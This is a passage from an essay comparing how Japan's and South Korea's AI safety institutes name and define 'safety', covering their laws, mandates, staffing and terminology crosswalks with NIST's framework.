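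The proportions are very different in Japan AISI's annual report, *AIセーフティ年次レポート 2025* (March 2026). It uses "AI *sēfuti*" about 70 times and *anzensei* 11 times, not counting the title page and table of contents. Many of the 70 uses are again in names, but the institute also writes freely of the scope of AI *sēfuti*, new problems in AI *sēfuti* and experts on AI *sēfuti*.

*Anzensei* tends to appear in both documents when the institute describes government policy. The phrase about a central body for *anzensei* comes from the government's Integrated Innovation Strategy 2024. Two more of the ten uses in the slides concern the ministries' policy on ensuring *anzensei*, and another two concern joint work with the partner research bodies. The last part of the annual report, on future plans, doesn't use *sēfuti*, and the first plan it lists is to create indicators for AI *anzensei*. This part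 also echoes the aim in the cabinet's AI plan of December 2025 of making Japan the world's leading country for developing and using AI, so the institute may simply have adopted the government's vocabulary.

Writers tend to use *sēfuti* for names and for the institute's own work, and *anzensei* for the government's policy, but they often depart from this pattern. In October 2024 Murakami, the director, gave a talk whose title described AI *anzensei* as supporting Japan's AI strategy. A month later the institute used almost the same title for a talk at a symposium on AI quality management, but replaced *anzensei* with *sēfuti*.

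Even people at the institute have found both words inadequate. *生成AIの安全性ベンチマークをAll Japan/One Teamで構築するプロジェクト* (Sekine, 2025), presented in October 2025, describes a project to build shared tests for generative AI. Sekine Satoshi worked at both the National Institute of Informatics and the AI institute, and was one of the AI institute's deputy directors by July 2026. The project's title uses *anzensei*, but Sekine gave its scope in English as "Safety & Security" and invited the audience to suggest a suitable Japanese term. He would call it "S&S" until somebody found one.

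Sekine's categories also divide the field differently from the guide. *Anzensei* is one of eight, alongside *sekyuriti*, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), agents, robotics and others. The guide also treats *anzensei* as one part of a larger whole, but it has separate elements for fairness and privacy, while Sekine put bias, discrimination and leaks of information under *anzensei*. The institute's staff seem to agree that *anzensei* is part of a larger field, but not on how much it covers.

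### A broad mandate

The July 2026 slides list three roles for the institute. It supports the government by carrying out surveys on AI *sēfuti*, examining evaluation methods and drawing up standards. As a national hub, it collects information from companies and universities and connects them with one another. It also leads on international coordination. Its scope still runs from AI's effects on society to data, and the institute says it will set priorities flexibly within that range.

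The institute has used this freedom. Besides the evaluation guide, its publications by March 2026 included a manual on attacking one's own AI systems to find weaknesses, a handbook on data quality and a framework for responding to AI incidents. It was also about to publish a guide for companies appointing a chief AI officer, which covers maximising return on investment as well as reducing risk. Its working groups dealt with health care, robotics, data quality and the certification of AI systems. Most of this work fits the six elements, though maximising return on investment is hard to place under any of them.

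Twelve ministries and agencies take part, up from ten in early 2025. The health, agriculture and transport ministries joined, but the total rose by only two because the institute now counts two offices of the Cabinet Secretariat as one member. The three new ministries deal with older kinds of *anzen*, such as the safety of medicines, food and railways. The National Police Agency, the National Cybersecurity Office, the defence ministry and the National Security Secretariat are also members.

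METI and the Digital Agency supervise IPA, which houses the institute's secretariat. The institute's early work reflects IPA's long involvement in information security. In May 2024, four months before the evaluation guide, IPA and the institute published surveys of the security threats that AI poses to businesses. Since February 2025 the institute has been meeting with outside experts to work out what "AI security" means, because the term has no settled definition, according to the 2026 annual report. They discuss how to harden AI systems against attack and what new weaknesses AI brings to the social systems that depend on it. The second topic goes well beyond the guide's *sekyuriti* element, which is about tampering with the AI itself.

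The March 2026 report describes a secretariat of six teams. The July slides instead show three groups, for strategy and planning, evaluation research, and safety verification. The last is called the *Anzen Kenshō Gurūpu*, so the institute has used the plain Japanese word *anzen* in the name of one of its own units, apparently without difficulty.

### The "unique situation" and the place of research

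Both annual reports have a section on the institute's "unique situation" and another on the problems that follow from it. Much of the first section applies to any AI safety institute, such as the observation that AI changes faster than earlier technologies and affects employment and culture. The institute also says that each country gives AI *sēfuti* a different scope, from the security of AI systems to legislation, intellectual property and personal data. It adds that the scope in the United States has extended to national security.

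The more specific problems are organisational. In Britain, according to the reports, one body inside a ministry makes both policy and technical decisions. In Japan, the Cabinet Office and the ministries set policy and instruct the institute, which then studies evaluation methods and standards. The institute describes itself as a "virtual organisation" whose members work under different rules on handling information, which makes it slow to react. It says civil service pay makes recruitment hard. It had about 30 people, including part-timers, in January 2025, and still about 30 in March 2026. By the Japanese institute's figures, the American institute had about 60 people at that point and the British one about 200.

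It also reports that users want it to cover the use of AI as well, rather than only going deeper into AI *sēfuti*. This puts pressure on a technical team to broaden the subject it is named for even further.

How much research the institute is said to do depends partly on the language of the report. The 2025 English report states the institute's first role twice in a row, first as "conducting research on AI safety" and then as "conducting surveys on AI safety". For the same role, the 2026 Japanese report uses only *chōsa* ("surveys"), as did the official task list of February 2024. A reader of the English report could easily imagine a research laboratory, which the Japanese text does not describe.

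The institute has nevertheless moved closer to research than its mid-2024 disclaimer suggests. Its agreement with five public research and technology bodies, including IPA, provides for joint research (*kenkyū*) as well as surveys. In June 2025 it published a technical paper in English cataloguing known attacks on AI systems, and in September 2025 it released its evaluation software as open source, with test data. Its plans in the 2026 report include developing the ability to evaluate models by itself and testing whether people could misuse the most advanced ones. The name of its new evaluation research group includes another loanword, *risāchi*.

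### What the law and the cabinet's plans call the field

The government has not adopted *sēfuti* as a general term. The title of its main AI law, the "Act on the Promotion of Research and Development and the Utilisation of AI-Related Technology", contains no word for safety. The Diet passed the law in 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September that year. In December 2025 the government's AI headquarters adopted guidelines on ensuring the *tekiseisei*, or "appropriateness", of AI research and use.

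The law also requires a basic plan, and the cabinet adopted the first on 23 December 2025. In English, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) has "Trustworthy AI" in its subtitle and a section called "Leading AI Governance". According to the institute's annual report, the plan discusses the institute in this section and calls for a drastic strengthening and an immediate doubling of its staff.

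The LDP had asked for much the same four days earlier, in an urgent proposal on strengthening the institute. The party had wanted an AI *anzen kenkyūjo* in 2023, but it now used the katakana name. It used the British institute as its benchmark and wanted developers around the world to commission evaluations from the Japanese institute before releasing their most advanced models. It also asked for more capacity to evaluate cybersecurity, so that Japan could cope with AI used in both attack and defense.

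Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae, who had spoken at the institute's first liaison meeting before taking office, called for a fuller plan by the summer of 2026. In April 2026, a Cabinet Office discussion paper made strengthening the institute one of six themes for the revision. The draft of the second plan, *人工知能基本計画（案）*, followed in July.

The draft gives the institute several security duties. Under a government cybersecurity package called Project YATA-Shield, it is to gather information on the cybersecurity performance of AI models and evaluate it. This seems to mean how well the models find and exploit weaknesses in software, since the draft describes autonomous AI attacks as a danger that has already begun to appear. The institute is also to collect and share international information on AI vulnerabilities and incidents, and to write guidelines that ensure *anzensei* and *sekyuriti* when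 people develop and use AI, including agents.

These duties do not fit neatly under *sekyuriti*, which the evaluation guide defines as protecting an AI system from people who tamper with it. Project YATA-Shield is about protecting other systems from people who use AI against them. In the guide, that danger falls under harmful output, which is part of *anzensei*.

The draft goes further and calls for the institute to actively evaluate powerful AI to deter events that threaten *kokka no anzen*, the safety of the nation, which an English translator would almost certainly write as "national security". A few months earlier, the institute had still mentioned national security as something the Americans had added to the scope of their work. The draft would add it in Japan too, using *anzen*, the word the institute's founders had left out of its name.

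The draft uses *anzensei* just as broadly. In a passage on industrial data, ensuring *anzensei* includes preventing trade secrets from leaking abroad, which would fit more naturally under *sekyuriti* as the guide uses the term. The draft's usual terms for the field as a whole are AI governance, *tekiseisei* and "AI that people can trust", and *sēfuti* appears only in the institute's name.

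## South Korea's institute: its name, its law and its mandate, 2024 to 2026

South Korea's institute is called *Ingongjineung Anjeon Yeonguso* (인공지능안전연구소), "artificial intelligence safety research institute". Koreans usually shorten this to AI안전연구소, which matches, character for character, the name *AI anzen kenkyūjo* (AI安全研究所) that Japan's governing party, the LDP, proposed in December 2023 and the Japanese government did not adopt. Anyone who translates "AI Safety Institute" using the Chinese-character vocabulary that the two languages share is likely to arrive at this name, and nothing suggests that Korean officials copied the LDP.

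### From the Seoul summit to the opening

Lee Jong-ho, then South Korea's science minister, announced the institute on 22 May 2024, after the ministers' session of the AI Seoul Summit. South Korea and Britain hosted the summit as the sequel to the 2023 AI Safety Summit, but left "safety" out of the title. In *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, President Yoon (2024) said that the 2023 summit in Britain had discussed AI safety and that the Seoul summit would expand the scope. The ministers' joint statement called for safety, innovation and inclusivity.

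The government kept only safety for the institute. According to Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024), Lee said that the country could not ignore its anxiety about the risks of new AI products. The institute would be part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a government research body based in Daejeon. Lee also promised closer cooperation among "AI safety institutes", so he was already using the phrase as the name of a type of organisation.

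Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November* reported that officials then visited Britain, the United States, Japan and other countries to study their institutes. So they knew about the Japanese institute, and presumably its loanword name, before they opened their own. Advisory and preparatory committees worked out the Korean institute's functions, and on 18 October 2024 the science ministry presented a plan with three divisions, for policy, evaluation and technology. The institute was to become an AI safety hub for the Asia-Pacific region, and one of its three goals was to help Korean AI companies make their products safe.

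The institute opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. The science ministry said the institute would respond to the risks of a fast-changing technology, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024). Its first director, Kim Myung-joo, had just returned from San Francisco, where the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had launched. He told reporters that the institute would collaborate with companies and not regulate them. Asia Business Daily reported that it opened with eight staff seconded from ETRI and planned for about 30, compared with about 130 at the British institute.

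No law mentioned the institute when it opened. The day before, a National Assembly committee had passed the bill that became the AI Basic Act, a merger of 19 bills, according to the OECD. The full Assembly passed it on 26 December. The government had announced the institute six months before the committee vote, so the name probably came from the ministry rather than legislators, although the ministry may have agreed on the wording with the bill's drafters.

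### The three parts of the name

*Ingongjineung* is the Sino-Korean word for artificial intelligence, made from the same characters as the Japanese *jinkō chinō*. It is a formal written term, and the AI Basic Act uses it throughout its headings, consistent with a language law that restricts foreign letters in official documents. Elsewhere the government uses "AI" freely. In November 2026, the science ministry and the institute launched a volunteer scheme called *AI Anjeon Jikimi* ("AI safety keepers"). The name combines English letters, a Sino-Korean noun and a native word derived from *jikida*, "to protect".

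The founders could have chosen *anjeonseong*, the word for safety as a property of a product or system, for the second part of the name. Korean writers were using both *anjeon* and *anjeonseong* to translate "safety". *Global AI Safety Institutes*, a September 2024 survey by Yoo, Noh and colleagues, called Britain's 2023 meeting the AI *anjeonseong* summit and the body Britain announced there the AI *anjeon* institute. Japan's Cabinet Office had made a similar distinction seven months earlier.

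The difference in Korean probably comes from how the two words are used in names. *Anjeonseong* implies the safety of a particular thing, so it suits a test report or a technical requirement. *Anjeon* can stand alone as a field of public responsibility, as in *Haengjeong Anjeonbu*, the Ministry of the Interior and Safety. An *anjeonseong* institute would have sounded like a laboratory that tests products, which is only part of the work the October plan described.

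*Yeonguso*, the last part, is the Korean reading of the characters for the Japanese *kenkyūjo*, and means "research institute". ETRI itself is a *yeonguwon*, which means much the same but often denotes a larger institution, and it has sections called *yeongusil*. *Yeonguso* falls between the two. But a *yeonguso* is not always a subordinate unit, and the Software Policy and Research Institute, where Yoo works, is an example of one that isn't.

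Korean writers translated "Institute" as *yeonguso*, whereas Japanese officials had treated it as a foreign proper name. Yoo, Noh and colleagues used *yeonguso* for both the American AI Safety Institute and its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They also translated the Japanese institute's katakana name as AI *anjeon yeonguso*.

The Korea AI Safety Institute has two English names because *yeonguso* literally means "research institute". Its English home page has used "AI Safety Institute" as the heading and "AI Safety Research Institute" in the line below. The science ministry also included "Research" in the English version of its announcement that the Act had passed (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2024). The word is accurate because developing safety technology was one of the institute's functions from the start, which was not true of Japan's institute.

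Lee's announcement, the October plan and Kim's remarks at the opening did not explain any part of the name. Kim did not explain it either in a long interview shortly before the institute's second anniversary, published as *AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다* ("AI risks are only beginning, and people who don't use it become victims too") (ZDNet Korea, 2026). The simplest explanation is that officials used the ordinary Korean translation of a name that other governments had already adopted. The survey by Yoo, Noh and colleagues supports this, because it uses the same name for the British, American, Japanese and Korean bodies. But it came out four months after Lee's announcement, so it cannot show that Koreans had settled on the translation before they needed it for their own institute.

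### Trustworthiness, security and the English loanword

The main alternative to *anjeon* was *sinroeseong* (신뢰성), "trustworthiness". The full title of the AI Basic Act refers to establishing a basis for trust (*sinroe*) and does not mention safety. The Act places the duty to ensure the safety of AI systems in a chapter on AI ethics and *sinroeseong*. Someone who read only the law might have expected South Korea to found an AI trustworthiness institute.

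Korean researchers disagree about whether safety or trustworthiness is the broader idea. In their study of the concept of AI safety, Yoo and colleagues treat trustworthiness as the broadest term, covering AI that is lawful, ethical, robust and accountable, and safety as one requirement for achieving it. Kim Yun-myeong (2024), in *AI 안전을 위한 규제와 거버넌스* ("Regulation and governance for AI safety"), instead treats *anjeon* (safety) as the policy goal, defined as protecting citizens from harm when people develop or use AI. Kim sees trustworthiness as one of the benefits society gets from pursuing that goal.

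Other writers use the two words together without saying how they are related. Jeon Jong-hong, a standards researcher at ETRI, did so in the title of an article on technical standards for the "safety and trustworthiness" of advanced AI. The government's national AI committee had a subcommittee on safety and trust, in which the institute took part. None of this shows that officials considered *sinroeseong* for the institute's name. If they did, its English equivalent would have been a drawback, since "AI Trustworthiness Institute" would not have matched the names of the AI safety institutes that Lee wanted to work with.

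Korean specialists use *boan*, the word for information security, broadly enough that it might have suited the institute. In December 2024, three weeks after the institute opened, two other ETRI researchers, Jin and Kim (2024), described sex crimes using deepfakes and phishing attacks using AI as new *boan* threats. At the opening, Kim Myung-joo had named deepfakes as a subject for *anjeon* evaluations, for which the institute already had a budget. So researchers in the same organisation used different words for the same problem. Oh Da-in, a journalist, used *boan* even more broadly in an article on national responses to AI security, whose main example of a new *boan* issue was fake news.

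A loanword was also possible. The Electronic Times, a technology newspaper, called its 2026 series on AI testing *AI seipeugadeu*, from English "safeguard". Oh used *sikyuriti*, from "security", but explained it to readers as a state of being *anjeon*. Korean writers who borrow an English word may therefore still need the ordinary Korean one to make the meaning clear.

Korean writers also connect a term with its international equivalent by printing the English in brackets. Yoo and colleagues, for example, repeatedly write AI *anjeon* followed by "(AI Safety)". This tells readers which foreign concept the writer means and keeps the term itself easy to understand. The katakana name used in Japan serves both purposes at once, but less successfully.

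### Why researchers found the term unsettled

Yoo, Noh and Cho published their study on 30 December 2024, a month after the institute opened, according to the Software Policy and Research Institute (SPRI), which reprinted it in its magazine in 2025. Noh and Cho worked at SPRI when they helped write the September survey of foreign institutes, but had moved to the new Korean institute by the time the study was published. The study is therefore good evidence of what people at the institute were thinking early on, but it is not an official definition.

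The paper gives a practical reason for wanting a clearer term. If the government does not know what AI safety includes, it cannot easily tell whether a new measure duplicates an existing policy or whether it has missed a risk. The definition also affects how the government spends money. A narrow definition favours research on preventing malfunctions, explaining what models do and testing the most advanced systems. A broad one also calls for rules on deepfakes and copyright, independent certification, insurance, and plans for failures that spread through finance, transport or health care.

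The study bases its account mainly on definitions from standards bodies, the European Union, the OECD and American government agencies, and does not survey how Koreans use the words. Its illustration of the terms surrounding "AI safety" is a word cloud generated by ChatGPT. The study is more useful as a proposal for organizing the concepts than as a measurement of the confusion.

They took the distinction between narrow and broad safety from earlier Korean work on software. In a 2020 study, the Software Policy and Research Institute had defined software safety narrowly as technical measures to prevent accidents caused by errors, and broadly as being well prepared for the many hazards that could injure or kill people. They applied the same distinction to AI, and thought that governments at the British and Seoul summits were using the broad sense.

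The narrow Korean sense of "safety" and AI *sēfuti* in Japan's evaluation guide both include fairness and transparency, so the ordinary Korean word and the English loanword in Japanese came to share much of their meaning. But the Japanese institute also included security (*sekyuriti*), while the Korean list omits the equivalent term, *boan*.

They do not treat security entirely consistently. They list it next to safety as a characteristic of trustworthy AI, and they take their definition of AI *boan* from the international scientific report chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which also separates the two. In their conclusions, however, they include protecting data and models from cyberattack in the research needed for narrow AI safety. These positions are compatible if security is a means to safety, since a system that an intruder can alter is hardly robust. But then the terms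 alone cannot determine which agency should do the work.

Attacks that people carry out *with* AI are easier to classify. The paper counts malicious code and voice phishing as malicious uses of AI, and preparing for misuse is part of broad AI safety.

### The definition in the AI Basic Act

The government promulgated the AI Basic Act on 21 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* records an amendment, promulgated on 20 January 2026, that changed the national AI committee and created a legal basis for AI research institutes. Article 12 of the Act still covers the safety institute.

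The headings of the amended Act, which the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) administers, show how the legislators divided up the vocabulary.

| Article | Subject | Korean word in the heading |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The AI Safety Institute | *anjeon* |
| 13 | Support for developing AI technology and using it safely | *anjeonhan*, "safe" |
| 29 | Measures to create a basis for trust in AI | *sinroe* |
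| 30 | Support for verifying and certifying AI | *anjeonseong* and *sinroeseong* |
| 32 | The duty to ensure AI safety | *anjeonseong* |

The official English translation uses "safety" for both *anjeon* and *anjeonseong*. The Korean text uses *anjeon* for the institute's work and *anjeonseong* for the safety of particular systems, which certifiers and companies deal with. No heading contains *boan* or *anbo* (national security). The amendment also added an article on *ingongjineung yeonguso*, or AI research institutes, so only *anjeon* now distinguishes the safety institute's name from theirs.

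Article 12 of the Act, as enacted in January 2025, defines AI *anjeon* as a state in which people's lives, bodies, property and so on are protected from risks that may arise in connection with AI, and in which the basis for trust in an AI society is maintained. The institute's purpose is to secure that state. Its tasks include analysing risks, studying policy and evaluation methods, developing technology and standards, and cooperating with other countries.

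The Act's definition is much broader than the ISO/IEC definition of safety as freedom from intolerable risk. It covers property as well as people, and the words "and so on" leave the list open. It also includes trust in the meaning of safety, reversing the approach of Yoo and colleagues, who had treated safety as one part of trustworthiness. The definition omits fairness, privacy and transparency, but a lawyer could argue that unfair or secretive systems undermine the basis for trust.

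Elsewhere the Act uses safety in a more ordinary sense. The English translation by Georgetown University's CSET, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), defines "high-impact AI" as systems that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights, which lists safety separately from rights. The fields covered include nuclear facilities, drinking water, medical devices and transport, where Korean officials dealt with *anjeon* long before AI. They also include hiring, loans and the assessment of pupils.

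The definition does not distinguish accidents from attacks, so an attack on an AI system can be a matter of *anjeon* under the Act. For example, if an intruder altered a hospital's diagnostic system and patients received the wrong treatment, the risk would have arisen in connection with AI and threatened their lives. The theft of a model's weights is harder to classify. The developer's loss might count as harm to property, but nobody else is necessarily harmed unless the thief uses the model. On the most natural reading, the Act covers attacks on AI because of their consequences and leaves the protection of systems for their own sake to information security laws.

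The duty in Article 32 is narrower than the institute's remit. It applies to systems trained with more computing power than a threshold set by decree. Their operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and be able to monitor and respond to accidents. Korean officials described the duty as the world's first legal safety obligation for frontier AI, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

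Safety is only one of the Act's aims. In an analysis for a state research institute on health and social affairs, Yang Seung-yeop wrote that the Act combines the European emphasis on rights with the American emphasis on industry, but leans towards industry. The AI safety institute's early promise to help Korean companies is consistent with this view.

### *Anjeon* alongside *boan* and *anbo*

South Korea already had organisations for information security and national security. The Korea Internet & Security Agency helps companies deal with cyberattacks, while the National Intelligence Service protects government networks. ETRI also has an older affiliate in this field, the *Gukga Boan Gisul Yeonguso*. Its English name is the National Security Research Institute, although its Korean name uses *boan*, not *anbo*.

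In March 2025 the presidential Office of National Security also set up a group to coordinate the government's work on AI (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, *「National AI Security Consultative Group」 Launched*, 2025). Seven agencies attended the first meeting, including the science, defence and foreign ministries, and the intelligence service became the secretariat. The "Security" in the group's English name could translate either *boan* or *anbo*, but the fact that the Office of National Security convened it suggests *anbo*. Yoon Jung-hyun, a researcher at the Institute for National Security Strategy, had argued a year earlier that AI was an *anbo* issue both because the state must protect it and because it can threaten the state.

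The group's subject matter overlaps with the safety institute's. The deputy national security adviser spoke of the misuse of AI and the loss of control over it. Both had been discussed at the institute's opening four months earlier, as two of three categories of AI risk. The third was technical limitations such as bias and malfunction. The government was now dealing with misuse and loss of control under both *anjeon* and national security.

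The Korea AI Safety Institute also works on national security. Its *AI Safety Policy* lists "national security risk response" as one of its core duties. Jeong Hyeon-jeong (2026) visited the institute for the Electronic Times in October 2026 and reported that it was testing Korean and foreign models for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, national security and autonomous action. The Korean text uses *saibeo boan* for cybersecurity and *gukga anbo* for national security, so in practice an *anjeon* (safety) evaluation can cover both *boan* and *anbo*.

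Kim Myung-joo also argued at an event in September 2026 that as military AI becomes more autonomous, people must still be able to stop it and trace what it has done, ZDNet Korea reported. Military AI is largely outside the Act, which exempts AI developed and used solely for defence or national security.

Cyberattacks are the best test of how well the division works. In the November 2026 interview, Kim said the institute could no longer rely on giving a model isolated security puzzles. Evaluators have to observe whether it can find a weakness, enter a system and reach a target. This testing fits the distinction Yoo and colleagues drew, because the danger comes from what people, or the model itself, might do with AI. An organisation responsible for *boan* would want the same results, since it has to defend the systems under attack.

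The Korea AI Safety Institute also works on attacks against AI. On its careers page, *AISI Career*, it asks applicants for experience in handling "security attacks", such as jailbreaks, and for knowledge of safety-critical software, nuclear systems and health care. The institute evidently wants people who prevent accidents as well as people who think like attackers.

The organisations differ more clearly in what they do than in the dangers they deal with. The institute evaluates models, studies risks and gives advice. The intelligence service and the Office of National Security coordinate the state's response, and the cybersecurity agencies handle intrusions. This division is an inference from their activities, but it explains why they can all work on AI-assisted hacking without doing exactly the same job. The words *anjeon*, *boan* and *anbo* indicate each organisation's background and main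 responsibility, but don't reliably show which risks it examines.

### The institute's work in late 2026

In his interview with ZDNet Korea on 19 November 2026, Kim said the institute's main achievement in two years had been learning to assess AI before people use it. It had evaluated the models in a government programme to develop Korean foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which companies build other products. It had also taken part in assessments for the internet company Kakao and the National Assembly before they introduced AI services, and had studied AI agent safety with a research body in Singapore.

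Language is one reason for South Korea to have its own evaluator. Kim said that a model can produce different safety results in English and in Korean, so a good score abroad does not establish that it is safe in South Korea. He also wanted other countries to recognise Korean evaluations so that companies would not have to repeat similar tests in each market.

AI agents have made testing harder and more expensive. Evaluators now have to watch an agent use several tools in a simulated environment, often over a long task and many repetitions. Kim wanted people to approve actions that are hard to undo, such as spending money or deleting important files, and said that another AI system should monitor agents because people cannot follow every step. He also wanted specialist companies to do some of the institute's testing, because judging whether AI helps people make dangerous chemicals takes different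 expertise from judging whether it makes teenagers addicted.

The institute cannot make developers cooperate. Kim called pre-release access to new models a major unsolved problem, since companies do not simply invite the institute to test them. He looked to diplomacy and regulation for a solution. The institute had asked the government for a shared testing facility cut off from outside networks, so that a mishap could not spread to other systems.

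Kim said that the institute neither licenses products nor stops their release, consistent with his promise at the opening that it would not be a regulator. It provides evidence, and companies and the government decide whether to release a system or restrict a dangerous function. Despite having *anjeon* in its name, the institute lacks the power to keep a product off the market, which Koreans may associate with the word because safety authorities for medicines and aviation have it.

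The institute is now trying to deal with the public more directly. It plans to open an AI safety portal in early 2027 at the earliest, where people can report dangerous incidents and get information or a referral to the responsible agency. The *AI Anjeon Jikimi* scheme began on 12 November 2026 with 80 volunteers, who report errors and risks in AI systems. The institute checks the reports, uses them in its research and passes them to the companies concerned. Kim also wanted developers to keep records of what users told an AI agent to do and what the agent did, so that investigators could find the cause of an accident, including one abroad that affected Korean users.

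His examples show that he understands *anjeon* broadly. In the interview, held on the day of South Korea's university entrance exam, he worried that candidates with AI glasses could cheat and put honest ones at a disadvantage. Such cheating would injure nobody and need not involve a malfunction, so his worry is much closer to the Act's aim of maintaining trust than to safety in the engineering sense.

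It is unclear whether a research institute can take responsibility for so much. In December 2026 Jeon Chang-bae, who heads an association for AI ethics, told Pressian, a Korean news site, that the country regulated AI less than the United States or China and needed a "control tower" to think about *anjeon*.

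## How foreign partners read the two names, 2024 to 2026

Both institutes use the English name "AI Safety Institute", so foreign officials who deal with them in English never see the difference between *sēfuti* and *anjeon*.

### One English name for a type of institution

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They praised the creation of public bodies, "including AI Safety Institutes", without naming any of them. Japan's institute was three months old, and South Korea's science minister announced his country's the next day. The British government presented Japan's institute as one of a type that Britain had invented. Its press release described the new bodies as "similar to the UK's AI Safety Institute" and gave the American, Japanese and Singaporean ones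 as examples. The examples appear in India Education Diary's copy of the release, *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, but not in the copy republished by UKTIN, a British telecoms network.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed, launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Canada's industry department, ISED, published the network's mission statement as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The statement refers to "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices" and lists the ten members by country or, for the EU, as the European Commission. It names neither the Japanese nor the Korean institute, and the Korean one did not formally open until six days after the launch. The members planned to work together on research, testing, guidance and inclusion. They recognised the importance of "cultural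 and linguistic diversity", but did not discuss whether "safety" meant the same thing in each member's language.

The difference also appears in translation. In the English text of the Seoul Declaration on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the leaders support efforts to create "AI safety institutes" and promise to cooperate on "safety research". The ministry's provisional Japanese translation calls the institutes AI *sēfuti insutityūto* and the research *anzensei* research. The ministry used the katakana name for the whole category, which would soon include a Korean institute with no loanword in its name. Korean writers, in turn, dropped the loanwords from the Japanese institute's name and called it an AI *anjeon yeonguso*.

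A few variations do reach English readers, such as "J-AISI". In its August 2025 presentation, *Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI)*, Japan AISI also used "AISI" as a common noun. It called itself the third AISI, after the British and American ones, and described some other members of the network as "AISI-equivalent institutions".

Korean newspapers have often added the word "Research" to the institute's name. In mid-2024, Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute* reported that the head of ETRI hoped to recruit a leading scholar, helped by the removal of a salary cap. The planned institute was to develop technology against AI hallucinations, misuse and the risks of growing autonomy, so an English reader who expected a research laboratory would have been roughly right. But readers can't learn anything about the word for safety from either "Research"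 or "J-".

### The American-Japanese comparison of terms

Officials have compared safety vocabulary in one place, a pair of "crosswalks", which are tables that match the parts of an American document with those of a Japanese one. The American document is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that NIST published in January 2023. The Japanese one is the AI Guidelines for Business, from which the Japanese institute later took its definition of AI *sēfuti*.

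NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, a list of such tables, names the Japanese institute as the provider of both the crosswalk of terminology, from the end of April 2024, and the crosswalk of concepts, from September. The institute aimed to check how the two documents relate. Because other countries had also compared their guidance with NIST's, Japan AISI pointed out that the American framework could serve as a common reference.

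NIST's *Crosswalk 1*, on terminology, matches the words as follows.

| American term | American definition | Japanese counterpart, in English |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | The system does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment | "Safety": businesses should not harm the lives, bodies and property of people involved with AI |
| Secure | The system stays confidential, intact and available because protections prevent unauthorised access and use | "Security": maintain the same three qualities, ensure the safe use of AI, and take measures that are reasonable with current technology |
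| Resilient | The system withstands unexpected events and changes, or degrades safely | None |
| Reliable, accurate and robust | The system works as required, gives results close to the truth and keeps performing in varied circumstances | Similar definitions, but as parts of "Safety" |

The American "Safe" and the Japanese "Safety" differ in two ways. The American definition describes a system, while the Japanese one is a duty of businesses. The Japanese principle is also broader because it includes accuracy and robustness, which NIST puts under "valid and reliable", a separate category from safe. If a chatbot gives wrong but harmless football scores, an American user of the NIST framework would call it unreliable, while a Japanese company could record the same fault under safety.

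"Secure" and "Security" are closer, since both rest on the standard trio of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The compilers found no clear mention of resilience in the Japanese guidelines, which acknowledge that nobody can eliminate every vulnerability. However, the guidelines arguably cover some of what NIST means by resilience under safety, because their definition of robustness also concerns a system that keeps performing when conditions change.

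In a note on explainability, the compilers also refer to peace of mind. They say that explanations should give stakeholders "a sense of satisfaction and security feeling". "Security feeling" is almost certainly a translation of *anshinkan*, the feeling of *anshin*. An American reader would have no way of knowing that it is unrelated to the security in the table above.

The crosswalk is entirely in English, so it compares NIST's terms with translations of the Japanese ones. "Safety" stands for the Japanese principle of *anzensei*, and "Security" for *sekyuriti kakuho*. The comparison does not include *sēfuti*, the word in the name of the institute that provided the crosswalk. This omission became more important in September 2024, when the institute defined AI *sēfuti* as having six elements, only one of which is *anzensei*. An American who looked up "Safety" in the crosswalk to learn what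 the AI Safety Institute worked on would have found only that one element.

The Japanese words appear in NIST's *AI リスクマネジメントフレームワーク（AI RMF 1.0）* (2023), in the translation of the American framework that the institute released in July 2024. The heading "Safe" becomes *anzen*, and "Secure and Resilient" becomes *sekyuriti to rejiriensu*. The translators were willing to borrow English words, even writing "trustworthiness" in katakana as *torasutowājinesu*, which few Japanese readers are likely to have seen before. Their choice of *anzen* for "safe" therefore suggests that they found it precise enough, even for a technical document.

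NIST's *Crosswalk 2* compares concepts across 39 topics and marks 33 of them "No differences noted", including "Safety" and "Secure and Resilient". According to a footnote, this means only that no major conceptual difference was identified. The label on "Secure and Resilient" is still hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that the Japanese guidelines do not clearly mention resilience. That entry also seems to cite the wrong Japanese principle, the eighth, which is about education, instead of the fifth, which is about security. One of the few differences recorded is that NIST puts more emphasis on having testers deliberately attack a system.

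Shared standards probably account for some of the agreement. When NIST was drafting its framework in 2022, Sugimura, a Japanese standards expert, asked NIST to keep its terms as compatible as possible with those of ISO/IEC. NIST took its final definition of "safe" from an ISO/IEC document, though there is no evidence that this request was the reason.

The Japanese ministries have revised their guidelines since the comparison, and "secure" still corresponds to more than one Japanese word. In a recent English edition, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications gives the aim as promoting the "safe and secure utilization of AI", where "safe and secure" probably translates the usual pair *anzen* and *anshin*. In a list of references from March 2026, the ministry used the loanword *sekyua* for "secure" in the title of a British guideline.

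### A Korean comparison without terms

The Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a Korean standards body, compiled South Korea's crosswalk with the American framework in consultation with NIST, and NIST (2024) published it in December. The crosswalk matches 67 checklist items from TTA's guidebook on trustworthy AI with the 72 subcategories of NIST's framework, but does not compare terms.

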